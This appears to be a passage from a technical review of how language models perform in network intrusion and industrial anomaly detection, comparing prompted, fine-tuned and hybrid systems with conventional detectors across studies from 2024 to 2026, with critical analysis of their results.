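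Llama 3 was also slow, taking 14 milliseconds per flow on a graphics card, nearly 7,000 times as long as the two microseconds a random forest took.

Houssel and colleagues then read some of Llama 3's explanations by hand, covering correct and incorrect verdicts of both kinds. They found the explanations convincing and mostly consistent with the values in the record, but some included invented facts. Llama 3 placed the source of the DNS query in China and its destination in the United States, when the source was in Japan and the destination belonged to the University of New South Wales. In another flow, it mistook protocol number 139 for NetBIOS, a Windows networking service that uses port 139 and is unrelated to protocol 139.

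Llama 3's reasoning was a more serious problem than its factual errors. It treated each suspicious feature separately instead of combining them into the signature of an attack. For example, it treated a port number of 0 as a sign of malice, although that value is normal for protocols that don't use ports. It also could not explain a SYN flood, one of the most familiar attacks, in which an attacker opens large numbers of connections without completing them. The evaluation was an informal reading of one small model's output, with no scores, so it is weak support for the claim that language models are good at explaining.

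### What later models can detect

Researchers have since fine-tuned language models on similar data with much better results. In *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on traffic from smart-home devices. With 50,000 flows per class, GPT-2, a 2019 model, reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) used traffic from the same two networks as the 2024 study. RoBERTa, another small model from 2019, scored 0.994 and 0.975, within 0.004 of XGBoost on both.

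Language models can learn to classify flows, so the failure of fine-tuning in 2024 was probably due to the training method or the setup. The models may even learn sensible signals. *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (Biswas, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each input feature contributed to the decisions of fine-tuned models, and concluded that the models relied on meaningful patterns of traffic behaviour.

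As with the relay detectors, knowledge of language seems to contribute very little to these scores. Mehavilla and colleagues also trained GPT-2 from random weights, so it had never read any text, and it again reached 0.96. A model trained this way is in effect another purpose-built detector, but it is slow. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, XGBoost processed about a million flows a second and RoBERTa about a hundred. The second step of the argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that a model does not learn what counts as normal from text, though it can learn this from labelled flows.

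Prompted models are the better test of what text alone provides, and the older ones still do badly. In *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) asked Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, to classify 300 flows from a 5G network as harmless or malicious. Its recall, averaged over the two classes, was 0.67, while XGBoost's was 0.99. When they added one example of each class to the prompt, Mistral labelled every flow malicious and its average recall fell to 0.50. *From Flows to Words* (2025), which tested adding warning flags to each flow, also lists giving every flow the same label among the risks of prompting.

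Results for 2025 models are mixed. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested seven open-weight models, including Qwen3 and some fine-tuned versions, on traffic from the same two networks. The models sorted flows into several classes, where random guessing would score a macro-F1 of about 0.20 to 0.25. Excluding all runs below 0.45, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.75 on UNSW and from 0.45 to 0.85 on CIC.

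Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model, did far better than GPT-4 had, though on different data. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) tested it on 2,000 network flows from NSL-KDD, an old public dataset. With no labelled examples, Gemini caught 80% of the attacks at a precision of 95%, for an F1 of 0.867. A random forest trained on all the labelled data scored only 0.765, mainly because it caught just 26% of the attacks whose types were absent from its training data. Gemini caught 69% of those.

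This result is a serious challenge to the claim that prompted models cannot detect attacks in flows, but it has several weaknesses:

- The prompt described the categories of attack, which makes the task easier.
- NSL-KDD has been public for so long that Gemini may have met descriptions of it, or even its records, in training.
- The random forest ranked the flows slightly better than Gemini did (an AUC of 0.964 against 0.959), so part of its deficit came from the threshold for raising an alarm.
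- Gemini's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless flows.

When the prompt included labelled examples, Gemini also caught only 0 to 7% of the unfamiliar attacks in which an outsider gains access to a machine. Each verdict took about two seconds, and a million would have cost about $1,070. Severo and colleagues still recommend such models for adding information to alerts, giving second opinions and examining selected difficult cases. None of these studies directly repeated the original experiment by testing a leading 2026 model on the two collections from 2024.

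### How eX-NIDS explains an alert

In *eX-NIDS*, published in July 2025, a conventional detector examines every network flow and passes only those it labels malicious to a language model. The model also receives the label and an instruction to explain it by citing specific values. It does not receive the detector's score or the features that produced that score.

Software then adds context to the prompt, using ordinary database lookups:

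- a definition of each field, with its unit of measurement;
- the names of the protocols, so that the model need not recall that protocol 17 is UDP;
- the location of each address and any reports linking it to past attacks;
- earlier connections between the same two addresses.

These additions target the errors found in 2024, and the web flow described above shows their effect. Without context, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave eight reasons why the flow was malicious. It cited, for example, the high source port, though client computers routinely use high ports, and destination port 80, because attackers like to blend in with web traffic. Most of the reasons would have fitted a harmless visit equally well. With context, GPT-4 added information an analyst could act on, namely that the source address had a record of trying to break into machines by guessing passwords and had contacted this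 server before.

Houssel and colleagues tested the system on 50 malicious flows from the CIC collection, and two experts checked each explanation. The experts counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was valid. They separately judged whether it used the record's fields properly and whether it contained invented or mistaken facts.

| Model | Prompt | Every argument correct | Fields used properly | No factual errors |
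|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Flow and label only | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3 70B | With context | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | Flow and label only | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | With context | 80% | 100% | 92% |

Context removed most of the factual errors from both models' explanations, but it improved GPT-4's arguments much more than Llama 3's. Llama 3 did not use the earlier connections, and nearly two thirds of its explanations still contained at least one bad argument.

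Even GPT-4's score may be too high. One field in the web flow gives the duration as 4,294,920 milliseconds, or about 71 minutes. GPT-4 listed this as suspicious both with and without context, and both times it also listed the high transfer rate of 200,000 bits per second. The duration and the rate cannot both be right, because 1,247 bytes take about 50 milliseconds at that rate. Two other fields give the duration as 47 milliseconds. The 71-minute figure is almost certainly a counter error, since it is exactly 47 milliseconds short of 2³² microseconds, as it would be if the counter had dropped below zero and wrapped around.

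GPT-4 again treated two features as separate clues, when comparing them would have exposed the mistake. The human reviewers may have missed the mistake too. Houssel and colleagues present the explanation with context as the more accurate one, and their scoring rules give 71 minutes as the correct reading of a nearly identical value.

Using language models only to explain alerts solves the problem of speed. With context, Llama 3 took about six seconds per explanation, and GPT-4 cost about $10 per thousand. That would be too slow and expensive for every flow on a busy network, but it is practical for a few hundred alerts a day.

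### Can a model explain what it cannot detect?

The main objection to this approach, made by Mehavilla and colleagues, is that a language model's explanations may be irrelevant or even misleading unless it can first classify flows accurately. If GPT-4 cannot distinguish a malicious flow from a harmless one, it cannot identify what makes the flow malicious, and it may simply produce reasons for whatever label it receives.

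Supporters of the division can reply that the model no longer has to detect the difference, because the detector supplies the verdict and the databases supply the facts the model lacks. The share of GPT-4's explanations that were correct rose from 40% to 80% when only the prompt changed, which is good evidence for this reply.

GPT-4's reply is weaker at explaining why the detector flagged a flow, because the label doesn't include the reasons. The detector may have flagged the flow for its packet sizes, while GPT-4 writes about the address's reputation. Houssel and colleagues note that a bad reputation may have nothing to do with the statistical anomaly that triggered the alarm. The analyst then gets another reason for suspicion, which may be useful, but doesn't learn why the detector flagged the flow.

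An earlier system, HuntGPT, gives its language model more information. According to *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), a random forest makes the decision, and two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate which features mattered most. GPT-3.5 puts the result into plain language. It receives the right information, but only tests of faithfulness can establish whether its text accurately reflects that information.

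The reply is harder to defend for false alarms. All 50 flows in the *eX-NIDS* test were real attacks, and the prompt identified them as attacks. In practice, an analyst often needs to know whether the alarm is wrong. Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection*, which used packets from a commercial security product. They asked prompted models to sort 100 events into five severity classes, and GPT-4 did best with a macro-F1 of 0.46. When they added the name the product had given each event, the prompted models did worse because they mistook more false alarms for successful attacks.

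The same event names helped BERT, a small language model that Bui and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples. Its recall, averaged over the five classes, rose from 0.92 to 0.98 when it also received the event name. BERT could learn from the labels how reliable each kind of alarm was. A prompted model lacks that information unless someone supplies it, and an instruction to explain why a flow is malicious doesn't give it the option of answering that the flow is harmless.

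## The case for combining them with other detectors

So far the disagreement has been about whether a language model should label inputs or explain another detector's labels, but in a combined system it may do neither. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM as an Algorithmist* that the model should work on the detection algorithm and not process the data at all. Other researchers send the model only the inputs that a detector that uses less compute leaves unresolved.

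| What the model does | When it runs | What decides on a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Writes detection code or rules | Once, before monitoring starts | The code or rules |
| Writes code that makes hard training cases | Once for each type of detector | The old detector plus a small classifier |
| Settles unclear cases | When fixed rules give no answer | The rules, or else the model |
| Teaches a smaller model | On selected inputs | The smaller model, or the teacher if it answers in time |

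A combined system may score well only because its other parts are good. To find out what the language model contributes, researchers have to remove it or replace it with something simpler and run the system again, which few have done.

### Writing the detector

The system in *LLM as Detector*, published in August 2026, turns a description of normal data into a program:

1. Software summarises a set of normal records. It computes the average, variance and range of each numerical column and the share of each category.
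2. A standard algorithm estimates which columns depend on which others, and a clustering method picks up to 100 typical records.
3. Gemini 3.0 receives all of this, with instructions for calculating three scores, and writes a Python program.
4. The program gives every new record a total score from 0 to 100, without calling the model again.

The first score rises when a value is far from its average or a category is rare. The second penalises an unusual value in one column when the columns it depends on look normal. The third uses the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), to measure how far a record's numerical values x, taken together, lie from the typical records. Here μ is the average of the typical records and Σ describes how their columns vary together. Two values that are ordinary separately can therefore produce a high score if they rarely occur together.

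The test covered 24 public datasets from medicine, finance, security and other fields. On the 12 that mix numbers and categories, the generated programs had an average AUC of 0.741. The best of the 15 other methods, a language model fine-tuned on normal records, averaged 0.697. On the 12 purely numerical datasets, several conventional detectors came close to the programs' average of 0.91. On two of the mixed datasets, which contain security logs and spyware attacks, the programs scored only 0.519 and 0.531, barely better than chance, and none of the other methods did much better.

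Most of the performance came from the simplest part of the summary. When the prompt included only averages, ranges and category shares, the average AUC was 0.711. The choice of model also mattered, since DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.707 with the full prompt and GPT-5.2 reached 0.722. However, none of the 15 competing detectors was a hand-written program that calculates the same three scores, though a programmer could write one from the prompt. The gain may therefore be due more to the scoring method than to the language model.

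The frozen tank, whose reported level stayed at 500 mm when it should have been rising, shows how much detection depends on the data in the summary. If each minute is one record, a program that follows the published formulas would miss the attack, because a level of 500 mm and an open valve are both ordinary. The second score penalises only a level that is unusual by itself.

An engineer could add a column for the change in level over ten minutes. It would show 0 mm where the tank should have gained 100 mm, but 0 mm is also an ordinary value, because the level stays still whenever the valve is shut and the pump is off. The third score uses only numerical columns, so it leaves out the valve's status. That score could catch the attack if the records also included a flow meter, since a high inflow with no rise in level would be a rare combination. What counts as normal depends on the records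 and the engineer's choice of columns. Gemini can write code only for what the summary contains, unless it adds a rule from general knowledge of tanks.

In *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning*, Zhang and Jain (2026) had models write short rules instead of a scoring program. The rules check a weekly measure of stock problems for each product at Amazon, where Zhang and Jain work. Several models first labelled charts of the measure, and the researchers kept only the labels that all the models agreed on. Human experts reviewed samples and corrected the models' instructions. A model then drafted a rule, software counted its errors against the labels, and the model revised it, for example by lowering a threshold if the rule missed too much. One finished rule flags any value of 80 or more, and another flags any value of at least 35 that is also five standard deviations above average.

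The table gives results for 10,000 products, 892 of which had an anomaly in the current week.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 93.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 4.3 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4, labelling every chart | 97.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Llama 3.2, labelling every chart | 93.9% | 92.0% | 93.0% | 1.3 hours |
| Amazon's existing detector | 80.0% | 84.0% | 81.9% | 21 minutes |

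The rules scored four F1 points lower than Claude but ran more than 4,000 times faster, and Amazon now uses them in production. The accuracy figures are less certain than the running times because models also produced the test labels, which experts reviewed. The scores partly measure agreement with other models, which favours Claude and the rules. The data contain no attacks.

Zhang and Jain also trained boosted trees on the same labels. The rules performed better than the trees during a holiday week, when anomalies became much more common. This favours simple rules, but it doesn't show how much the language model contributed, because the trees also learned from labels that models had produced.

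For the tank, a learned rule might raise an alarm if the valve is open, the pump is off and the level has risen by less than 50 mm in ten minutes. The 50 mm threshold would come from labelled examples of normal filling. An engineer who knows that the tank gains 10 mm a minute could write the same rule directly, so this method is probably most useful where nobody has written down how the equipment behaves.

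### Making hard training cases

Ye and colleagues keep the existing detector and try to repair its weaknesses. One of their examples is the isolation forest, a common detector that repeatedly splits the data at random, one column at a time. A record that ends up alone after a few splits is probably an anomaly. Isolating a record takes many splits when each value is ordinary and only the relation between two columns is broken, so the method struggles with anomalies like the frozen tank.

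Their system, LLM-DAS, works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a description of how the detector works. It receives no data.
2. From the description, it identifies a weakness and writes a function that makes artificial anomalies the detector would find hard. For the isolation forest, the function takes normal records that already look slightly suspicious and moves them a little way outside the normal data, in directions that keep the suspicion score low.
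3. The user runs the function on local normal data, then trains a small classifier to separate the real records from the artificial ones.
4. The final score adds the classifier's score to that of the original detector.

In the third step, the user's own records define what counts as normal. The same function works on any dataset, so the user pays for the model only once per type of detector.

Ye and colleagues tested five detectors on 36 public datasets, and each detector's average AUC rose by between 0.027 and 0.044. The isolation forest rose from 0.756 to 0.794 and improved on 28 datasets. DRL, a recent neural network and the strongest of the five, rose from 0.851 to 0.878 but improved on only 21. Gains were much larger when the test targeted a detector's weakness. On artificial anomalies that broke the relations between columns, the isolation forest's score rose from 0.419 to 0.701.

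This study provides better evidence of the model's own contribution than the work on generated detectors. Ye and colleagues compared the model's functions with simple ways of making artificial anomalies, such as adding random noise. The simple methods gave inconsistent results, and random outliers made DRL perform much worse.

They also tried giving a detector functions written for other detectors. On seven datasets, the function written for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, improved that detector's area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 0.030. A function written for the isolation forest improved it by 0.008, and one written for a third method reduced it by 0.021. Gemini had evidently tailored the code to each detector. The study does not compare Gemini's functions with a specialist's, which might have been equally good.

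The method can also make detection worse. If the real anomalies are easy to spot, very hard artificial ones can distort the boundary the classifier learns. On the Cardio dataset, the isolation forest's score fell from 0.702 to 0.622. When Ye and colleagues asked for easier artificial anomalies, the score rose to 0.718. They knew which setting was better because they had labelled anomalies to test on, which an operator often lacks.

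### Calling the model when the rules give no answer

Several systems for industrial plants use a digital twin, which is a software copy that follows the real plant's readings. Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, built one for SWaT, the water treatment testbed. Their twin replays recorded data and does not calculate the plant's physics. Detection has four steps:

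1. The twin takes overlapping 30-second windows of readings and computes features such as slope, variation and the number of times a valve switches.
2. Four fixed rules look for a false tank level, a forced valve, frozen sensors and a slow drift.
3. If no rule matches, a language model receives the window and returns a verdict in a fixed format, with the type of attack, its likely path and a confidence figure.
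4. Software rejects malformed or physically implausible verdicts. It raises an alarm only if most of the recent windows agree.

The test used four attacks within the first 1,400 rows of data. The system detected each attack within one window of its start and raised no false alarms. An isolation forest caught one of the four and flagged 273 harmless windows.

Four attacks is a very small test, and Kampourakis and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the rules to SWaT and validated them only on these four. The 1,400 rows are also just 0.3% of the recording. In a run over 10,000 rows, the system raised alarms only at rows 4,896–4,902 and 7,586–7,597, and the researchers judged both to be genuine abnormal behaviour.

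That run may also include a serious miss. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a SWaT recording of the same length and shows an attack from about 1,750 to 2,700 seconds, in which the attacker forced open the first tank's inlet valve. If both studies used the same recording and numbered it from the same starting point, at one row a second, Kampourakis and colleagues' system raised no alarm during this attack, which lasted more than 15 minutes.

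The language model's role in the original result is unclear because Kampourakis and colleagues report no run without it. They got identical results from Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that the rules did most of the detecting, and they say that the model is not the main driver of detection.

The model would also probably run more than occasionally. The published rules recognise only attacks, so a window of normal operation should match none of them and go to the model. Attacks took up just 200 of the 1,400 rows.

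The frozen tank would get past all four rules. The false-level rule flags a sustained rise, but this level is flat. The valve doesn't switch, the reading doesn't drift, and the frozen-sensor rule requires several sensors to go flat together. The language model would therefore have to catch the attack. The tank's level should rise 5 mm in 30 seconds, but the twin has no physical model to calculate this, so the language model would have to infer it from earlier readings or general knowledge. The false-level rule could also raise a false alarm on a tank that reports its true level, because that level rises steadily while the valve is open, which is close to the rule's published description.

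Woo and colleagues avoid much of this by learning what is normal for each combination of valve and pump settings. Their software groups normal 30-second windows that have similar levels and behaviour. For each group, it measures 13 features, including the highest and lowest values and the slopes, and stores the ranges that cover nearly all the windows. It accepts a new window that fits a stored range or lies close to one, and raises an alarm if the window clearly departs from them. GPT-5 mini classifies a window only if the result is ambiguous, for example because the training data lacked the plant's current combination of settings. With the tank's valve open and pump off, normal windows would show a rise of about 5 mm. A flat window would probably fall outside the stored range and raise an alarm without using the model.

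Woo and colleagues also answer the objection about too few attacks by using three datasets, one of which contains 50 attack scenarios. Their detector's F1 on SWaT was 0.892, against 0.837 for the best of nine others. That same rival scored higher on the other two datasets, with 0.607 against 0.583 on WADI and 0.803 against 0.733 on HAI. Woo and colleagues attribute this to the plants' many combinations of settings, which leave few normal examples of each. They took some of the rivals' figures from earlier papers. They don't report results without GPT-5 mini or how many cases it decided, so its contribution to detection is unknown.

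*Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) tests a digital twin with and without a language model. The twin failed completely on HAI and BATADAL when it checked each moment separately. It began to detect attacks once it kept a memory of earlier violations, and adding a language model made no measurable difference. A digital twin with a language model attached can therefore detect attacks without the model's help. The model in this system mainly interpreted alarms, so the result doesn't rule out that a model could help with undecided cases.

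### Teaching a model that runs in the car

In cars, the constraint is time. A car's controllers exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus, which doesn't check who sent a message. An attacker with access can therefore forge a speed reading or flood the network. A detector in the car must be small and fast, and if it is trained only on that car's data, it may have few examples of some kinds of attack.

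Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CANMentor*, a November study, connect such a detector to a language model in the cloud:

1. A neural network of less than one megabyte classifies each window of 64 messages in the car.
2. If its confidence is below 90%, the car sends an altered copy of the window to the cloud. It also sends a random 0.5% of the other windows, to find mistakes made with high confidence.
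3. The car uses the cloud model's verdict if it arrives within a time limit, and otherwise its own.
4. The small network later trains on the cloud model's answers.

A separate encoder turns the messages into lists of numbers, which go directly into the cloud model in place of text. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled CAN data. Those labels and each car's own training data define what counts as normal.

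The tests simulated five cars with different mixes of attacks in their training data. On one dataset, ROAD, the weakest detector's accuracy rose from 62.5% to about 97%. Another car had only two training windows of an attack that falsifies the engine coolant temperature. Its detector caught 0.6% of such windows before the extra training and 73% to 90% afterwards, depending on the teacher. Liu and colleagues left out the cars whose detectors were already very good, so these gains are a poor guide to the average car.

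They also replaced the language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a conventional recurrent network of about the same size. The table shows how well the two weakest cars then learned.

| Car | Macro-F1 before | After learning from Qwen | After learning from the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few coolant attacks in training | 0.840 | 0.972 | 0.937 |
| Few normal and random-message windows in training | 0.778 | 0.972 | 0.829 |

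This is a fair test because it rules out size as the explanation. However, Qwen also differs from the recurrent network in its internal design, so the test can't separate the effect of design from the effect of training on text. Liu and colleagues did not train a copy of Qwen from random weights, as Mehavilla and colleagues did with GPT-2.

Qwen's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar data. After training on one car dataset, it distinguished normal windows from random-message attacks in another with only 64% accuracy. The recurrent networks gave every window the same label and scored 50%.

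The small network takes 0.6 milliseconds per window, while the language models tested as teachers take 27 to 34 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues did not measure how long it takes to send data to the cloud and back. On a slow connection, the car would often have to rely on the small network alone.

### Faulty rules and new targets

A mistake in generated code can be worse than a mistake in a single verdict, because it affects every input until somebody notices. Supporters can reply that engineers can test a rule before using it. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for Suricata, a widely used network intrusion detector, tests each draft, and revises it using the examples it gets wrong. The finished rules detected 81.5% of attacks, compared with 41.3% without the revision loop.

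The false positive rate was zero in both cases, so an engineer who checked only for false alarms would not have noticed that the unrevised rules missed more than half of the attacks. Testing therefore requires examples of attacks, and examples of new attacks are hard to get.

Hand-written rules may also be good enough. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) tested a malicious-code detector built around GPT-4o. The detector was 91.9% accurate with hand-written rules, compared with 90.4% when GPT-4o judged the code directly.

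Another objection is that every added part gives attackers something new to target. Someone who can tamper with the records used to describe normal operation could make the generated code classify an attack as normal. A compromised cloud model could mislead every car that learns from it. An attacker could also delay the cloud's replies, so that a car falls back on its own weaker detector.

The risk depends on when the model runs. If it only writes code in advance, an attacker can't influence it through the inputs that the code later scores. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that calling the model only when the rules are inconclusive also leaves less to attack. That argument is weaker, because an attacker who knows the rules can design an input that matches none of them, so that the language model makes the decision.

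Liu and colleagues tested one kind of attacker, who intercepts the altered copies and tries to recover the original messages. At the settings they chose, the best attempt had only about 5% fewer bit errors than guessing from typical traffic. They did not test an attacker who tampers with the teacher's answers.

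## Whether models know what normal data look like

Anomaly awareness means having a usable standard of what is normal for a particular system, for comparing new inputs. In most of the combined systems, an engineer or a piece of software supplied that standard. A prompted classifier that works alone has to get it from its training or its prompt.

Judging some readings requires knowledge of the specific system. A model may have read that a tank fills when its inlet valve opens, and that may be enough for it to recognize that a level frozen at 500 mm while the valve is open is wrong. To judge a level that rises by 7 mm a minute, the model also needs to know that the tank normally gains 10 mm a minute and how much its readings usually vary from that rate.

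### The probability of the data and the probability of a word

Under the definition Zhou and Yu use, a detector flags a value xₜ when p(xₜ | history) < ε, so it needs an estimate of p and a threshold ε. Engineers can estimate p from the system's normal records or from a physical law. They can set ε by checking how often p falls below it for normal records.

A prompted classifier instead calculates the probability of a word. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the prompt ends with a request for a label, the result depends on P("anomaly" | instructions, data as text). The model learns this probability from the words that tend to follow other words, and that training does not ensure that the probability rises when the numbers become less probable for a given plant.

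Even a perfect classifier would need more than p. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is an anomaly are:

P(anomaly | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | anomaly) / p(x | normal)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Here π is the base rate of anomalies. Suppose a window of readings is ten times as likely in normal operation as in an attack. If π is 5%, the odds of an attack are 0.1 × 0.05/0.95, or about 1 to 190. If the model behaves as though π were 95%, the same readings give odds of 1.9 to 1, and it labels the window an anomaly. A prompt could easily push a model toward too high a π, since a request to list the anomalies in a series suggests that there are some.

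A model can therefore fail in several ways, each of which needs a different fix. It may lack information about what this system normally does, so its estimate of p(x | normal) is wrong. It may misread the numbers and so judge a different x. Or it may rank inputs sensibly but flag far too many of them, which is a calibration problem.

### Asking for the anomalies or forecasting the data

A language model does calculate one probability that resembles p. Given a run of numbers, it assigns probabilities to the digits that could come next, so it is a forecaster of sorts. SIGLLM, the system Alnegheimish and colleagues built in 2024, has one method that prompts the model for the anomalies and another that uses the model's forecasts.

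The first method prompts the model ten times to list the anomalous values in a window, and keeps the values that appear often enough. The second gives the model 140 values and has it forecast the next five, again ten times. Software then combines the forecasts, measures how far the real values fall from them, and flags errors more than four standard deviations from the average error in that stretch of the series. Because the software sets this threshold, the model doesn't have to judge which values are anomalous.

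The test used 492 time series with 2,349 anomalies. When asked directly to find anomalies, the models flagged far too many values, sometimes more than half of those in a window. Alnegheimish and colleagues discarded those answers and tuned the filters, but precision was still only 22% for Mistral 7B and 16% for GPT-3.5, with F1 scores of 0.223 and 0.133. Forecasting with Mistral had an F1 score of 0.525, compared with 0.753 for the best trained detector.

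The forecasting score overstates performance because it takes the best of 16 ways of calculating the error, chosen separately for each of the 11 datasets. The best single version averaged 0.410, below the 0.458 of a simple moving average. Forecasting still did much better than asking the model directly.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests two much larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The data came from simulated satellites in which the readings from a star sensor or gyroscope froze, shifted by a fixed amount or drifted. Some tests used one signal. Others used several, with the fault either in a backup sensor or in one that helped steer the satellite. The table gives F1 scores and includes GCAD, a neural network trained on normal telemetry, for comparison.

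| Detector | One signal | Several, backup sensor | Several, active sensor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, asked | 0.493 | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.712 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3, asked | 0.485 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.710 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.533 |
| GCAD, trained | 0.319 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.724 |

Forecasting again scored higher. Half of the test points were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every point would have had an F1 of 0.667, and the language models beat that figure only when they forecast a single signal. Liu and colleagues also measured how often the models labeled a whole window correctly. With several signals, this accuracy ranged from 41% to 57%, which they describe as almost indistinguishable from guessing. They concluded from the models' outputs that the main mistake was treating ordinary fluctuations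 in the healthy sensors as anomalies.

In *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) warn that forecasting may miss anomalies if a model is capable enough to predict them as accurately as normal data, which leaves no error to measure. A frozen sensor is an obvious example, because a flat line is easy to predict. In the satellite tests, the forecasting method GCAD scored zero on single frozen signals. Qwen3 scored 0.776 when asked directly about anomalies and 0.507 when forecasting, although DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better by forecasting.

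The tank's flat level would probably cause the same problem. GPT-3.5 might not process it at all, since it returned a "repetitive prompt" error on windows full of identical values. Alnegheimish and colleagues counted those windows as containing no detected anomaly.

### When almost everything is an anomaly

The satellite tests involved a modest number of sensors. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, tested five language models on a much larger system. Their benchmark, SHAD, appeared in October 2026 and contains 215 recordings from clusters of cloud storage servers. Each covers about 18 hours and contains 171 measurements taken every minute, or roughly 175,000 numbers.

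In 83 recordings the cluster ran normally. In the other 132, engineers caused a failure by disconnecting disks, blocking or degrading a server's network connection, or killing storage processes. These are faults rather than attacks, but in both cases the model must first notice that the system is no longer running normally.

The models came from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and Mistral families. They received the recordings in three forms:

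- a set of summary statistics for every measurement;
- an image with a small plot of every measurement;
- a description of that image, written by the same model.

The prompt then included questions about whether an anomaly was present, when it happened, its type and severity, and which measurement it affected.

Most models labelled every series anomalous, whichever form of the data they received. Grok was the exception and labelled most series normal, especially when given the statistics. Stanzione and colleagues report F1 scores of about 0.47 for almost all the models, which could look like weak but real ability.

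A short calculation shows otherwise. A program that always answered "anomaly" would have a precision of 132/215, or 0.614, and perfect recall. Its F1 on the anomalous series would be 2 × 0.614/1.614, or 0.761, and its F1 on the normal series would be zero. Weighted by the size of each class, the average is:

0.614 × 0.761 + 0.386 × 0 = 0.467

Stanzione and colleagues don't specify how they weighted their F1 measure, but this version fits. The F1 for anomalies alone would have been 0.76, and an equal average of the two classes would have been 0.38. Claude and Mistral both averaged 0.478, the score of a model that recognised only one of the 83 normal recordings and flagged everything else. Tossing a coin for each recording would score about 0.51, which is higher than the average for any of the five models.

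Two further conditions help separate calibration from knowledge. In one, the models were told in the prompt that an anomaly was present, as if a perfect detector had already found it. In the other, they were also told which parts of the system were affected. The first column below shows the five models' average unaided scores, measured by F1 for type and severity and by accuracy for the other two tasks.

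| Task | Unaided score | Gain when told an anomaly is present | Gain when also told the affected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure | 0.18 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Severity | 0.16 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| One affected measurement | 0.02 | +0.07 | Answer supplied |
| Time of the anomaly | 0.06 | +0.08 | +0.14 |

Even with these hints, the models usually couldn't find the part of the recording that looked least normal, including when they were told which components to examine. If their only fault had been raising alarms too quickly, the hints should have solved most of the problem, because a model that has been told something is wrong no longer needs a threshold for deciding whether to raise an alarm.

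The models were at a disadvantage because they saw no labelled recordings, while the best group of conventional detectors had trained on all 83 normal runs. Stanzione and colleagues also allowed only one call per recording and present the results as a simple baseline. A larger model might not have helped much, since Mistral Medium identified the timing of 14% of the anomalies from the plots and Mistral Large only 7%.

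The trained detectors had limits too. Those trained on normal runs were better at detecting faint failures, such as the loss of one disk, but a clustering method without that training did better when a whole server failed, because most measurements then took values unlike anything in the normal runs. Stanzione and colleagues also used three detectors' scores to rank the measurements by how much they contributed to the anomaly. The rankings were about as good as random ones, so a detector that can recognize abnormal behavior in the system as a whole may not reliably show which part has failed.

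### Numbers, plots and step-by-step reasoning

The models might recognise normal data if they could read it better. Zhou and Yu examined this possibility in 2024 with two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two open-weight ones, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternVL2-Llama3-76B. They generated artificial time series to control the type of anomaly. Some series had values outside the normal range, and others had isolated points that did not fit their surroundings, a change in frequency or a change in trend.

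The models usually did better with a plot than with the same series written as numbers, but plots did not help the commercial models detect a change of rhythm. Shortening a series from 1,000 values to 300 also improved the results, even though it discarded information. Both findings suggest that long strings of digits are a poor way to show a model a pattern.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse for every model and type of anomaly. The prompt told the model to describe the general pattern, look for departures from it, and decide whether they were anomalies, which is close to what anomaly awareness requires. Zhou and Yu also gave the models misleading examples of arithmetic that cut their accuracy at adding five-digit numbers to 12%. Detection hardly changed, so the models were evidently not relying on arithmetic to detect anomalies.

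These results come from older, mostly small models, none of which were trained to reason at length before answering. More recent tests give partly different results.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) explains why language models have trouble with numbers written as text. A tokenizer splits numbers according to how often strings occurred in its training text, so 12345 may become one token while 12346 becomes "123" and "46". The split can obscure place value. In 9.11 and 9.9, the pieces after the decimal point are "11" and "9", and models have answered that 9.11 is larger. Tokens also have no built-in order, so a model must learn from examples that 11 comes after 10.

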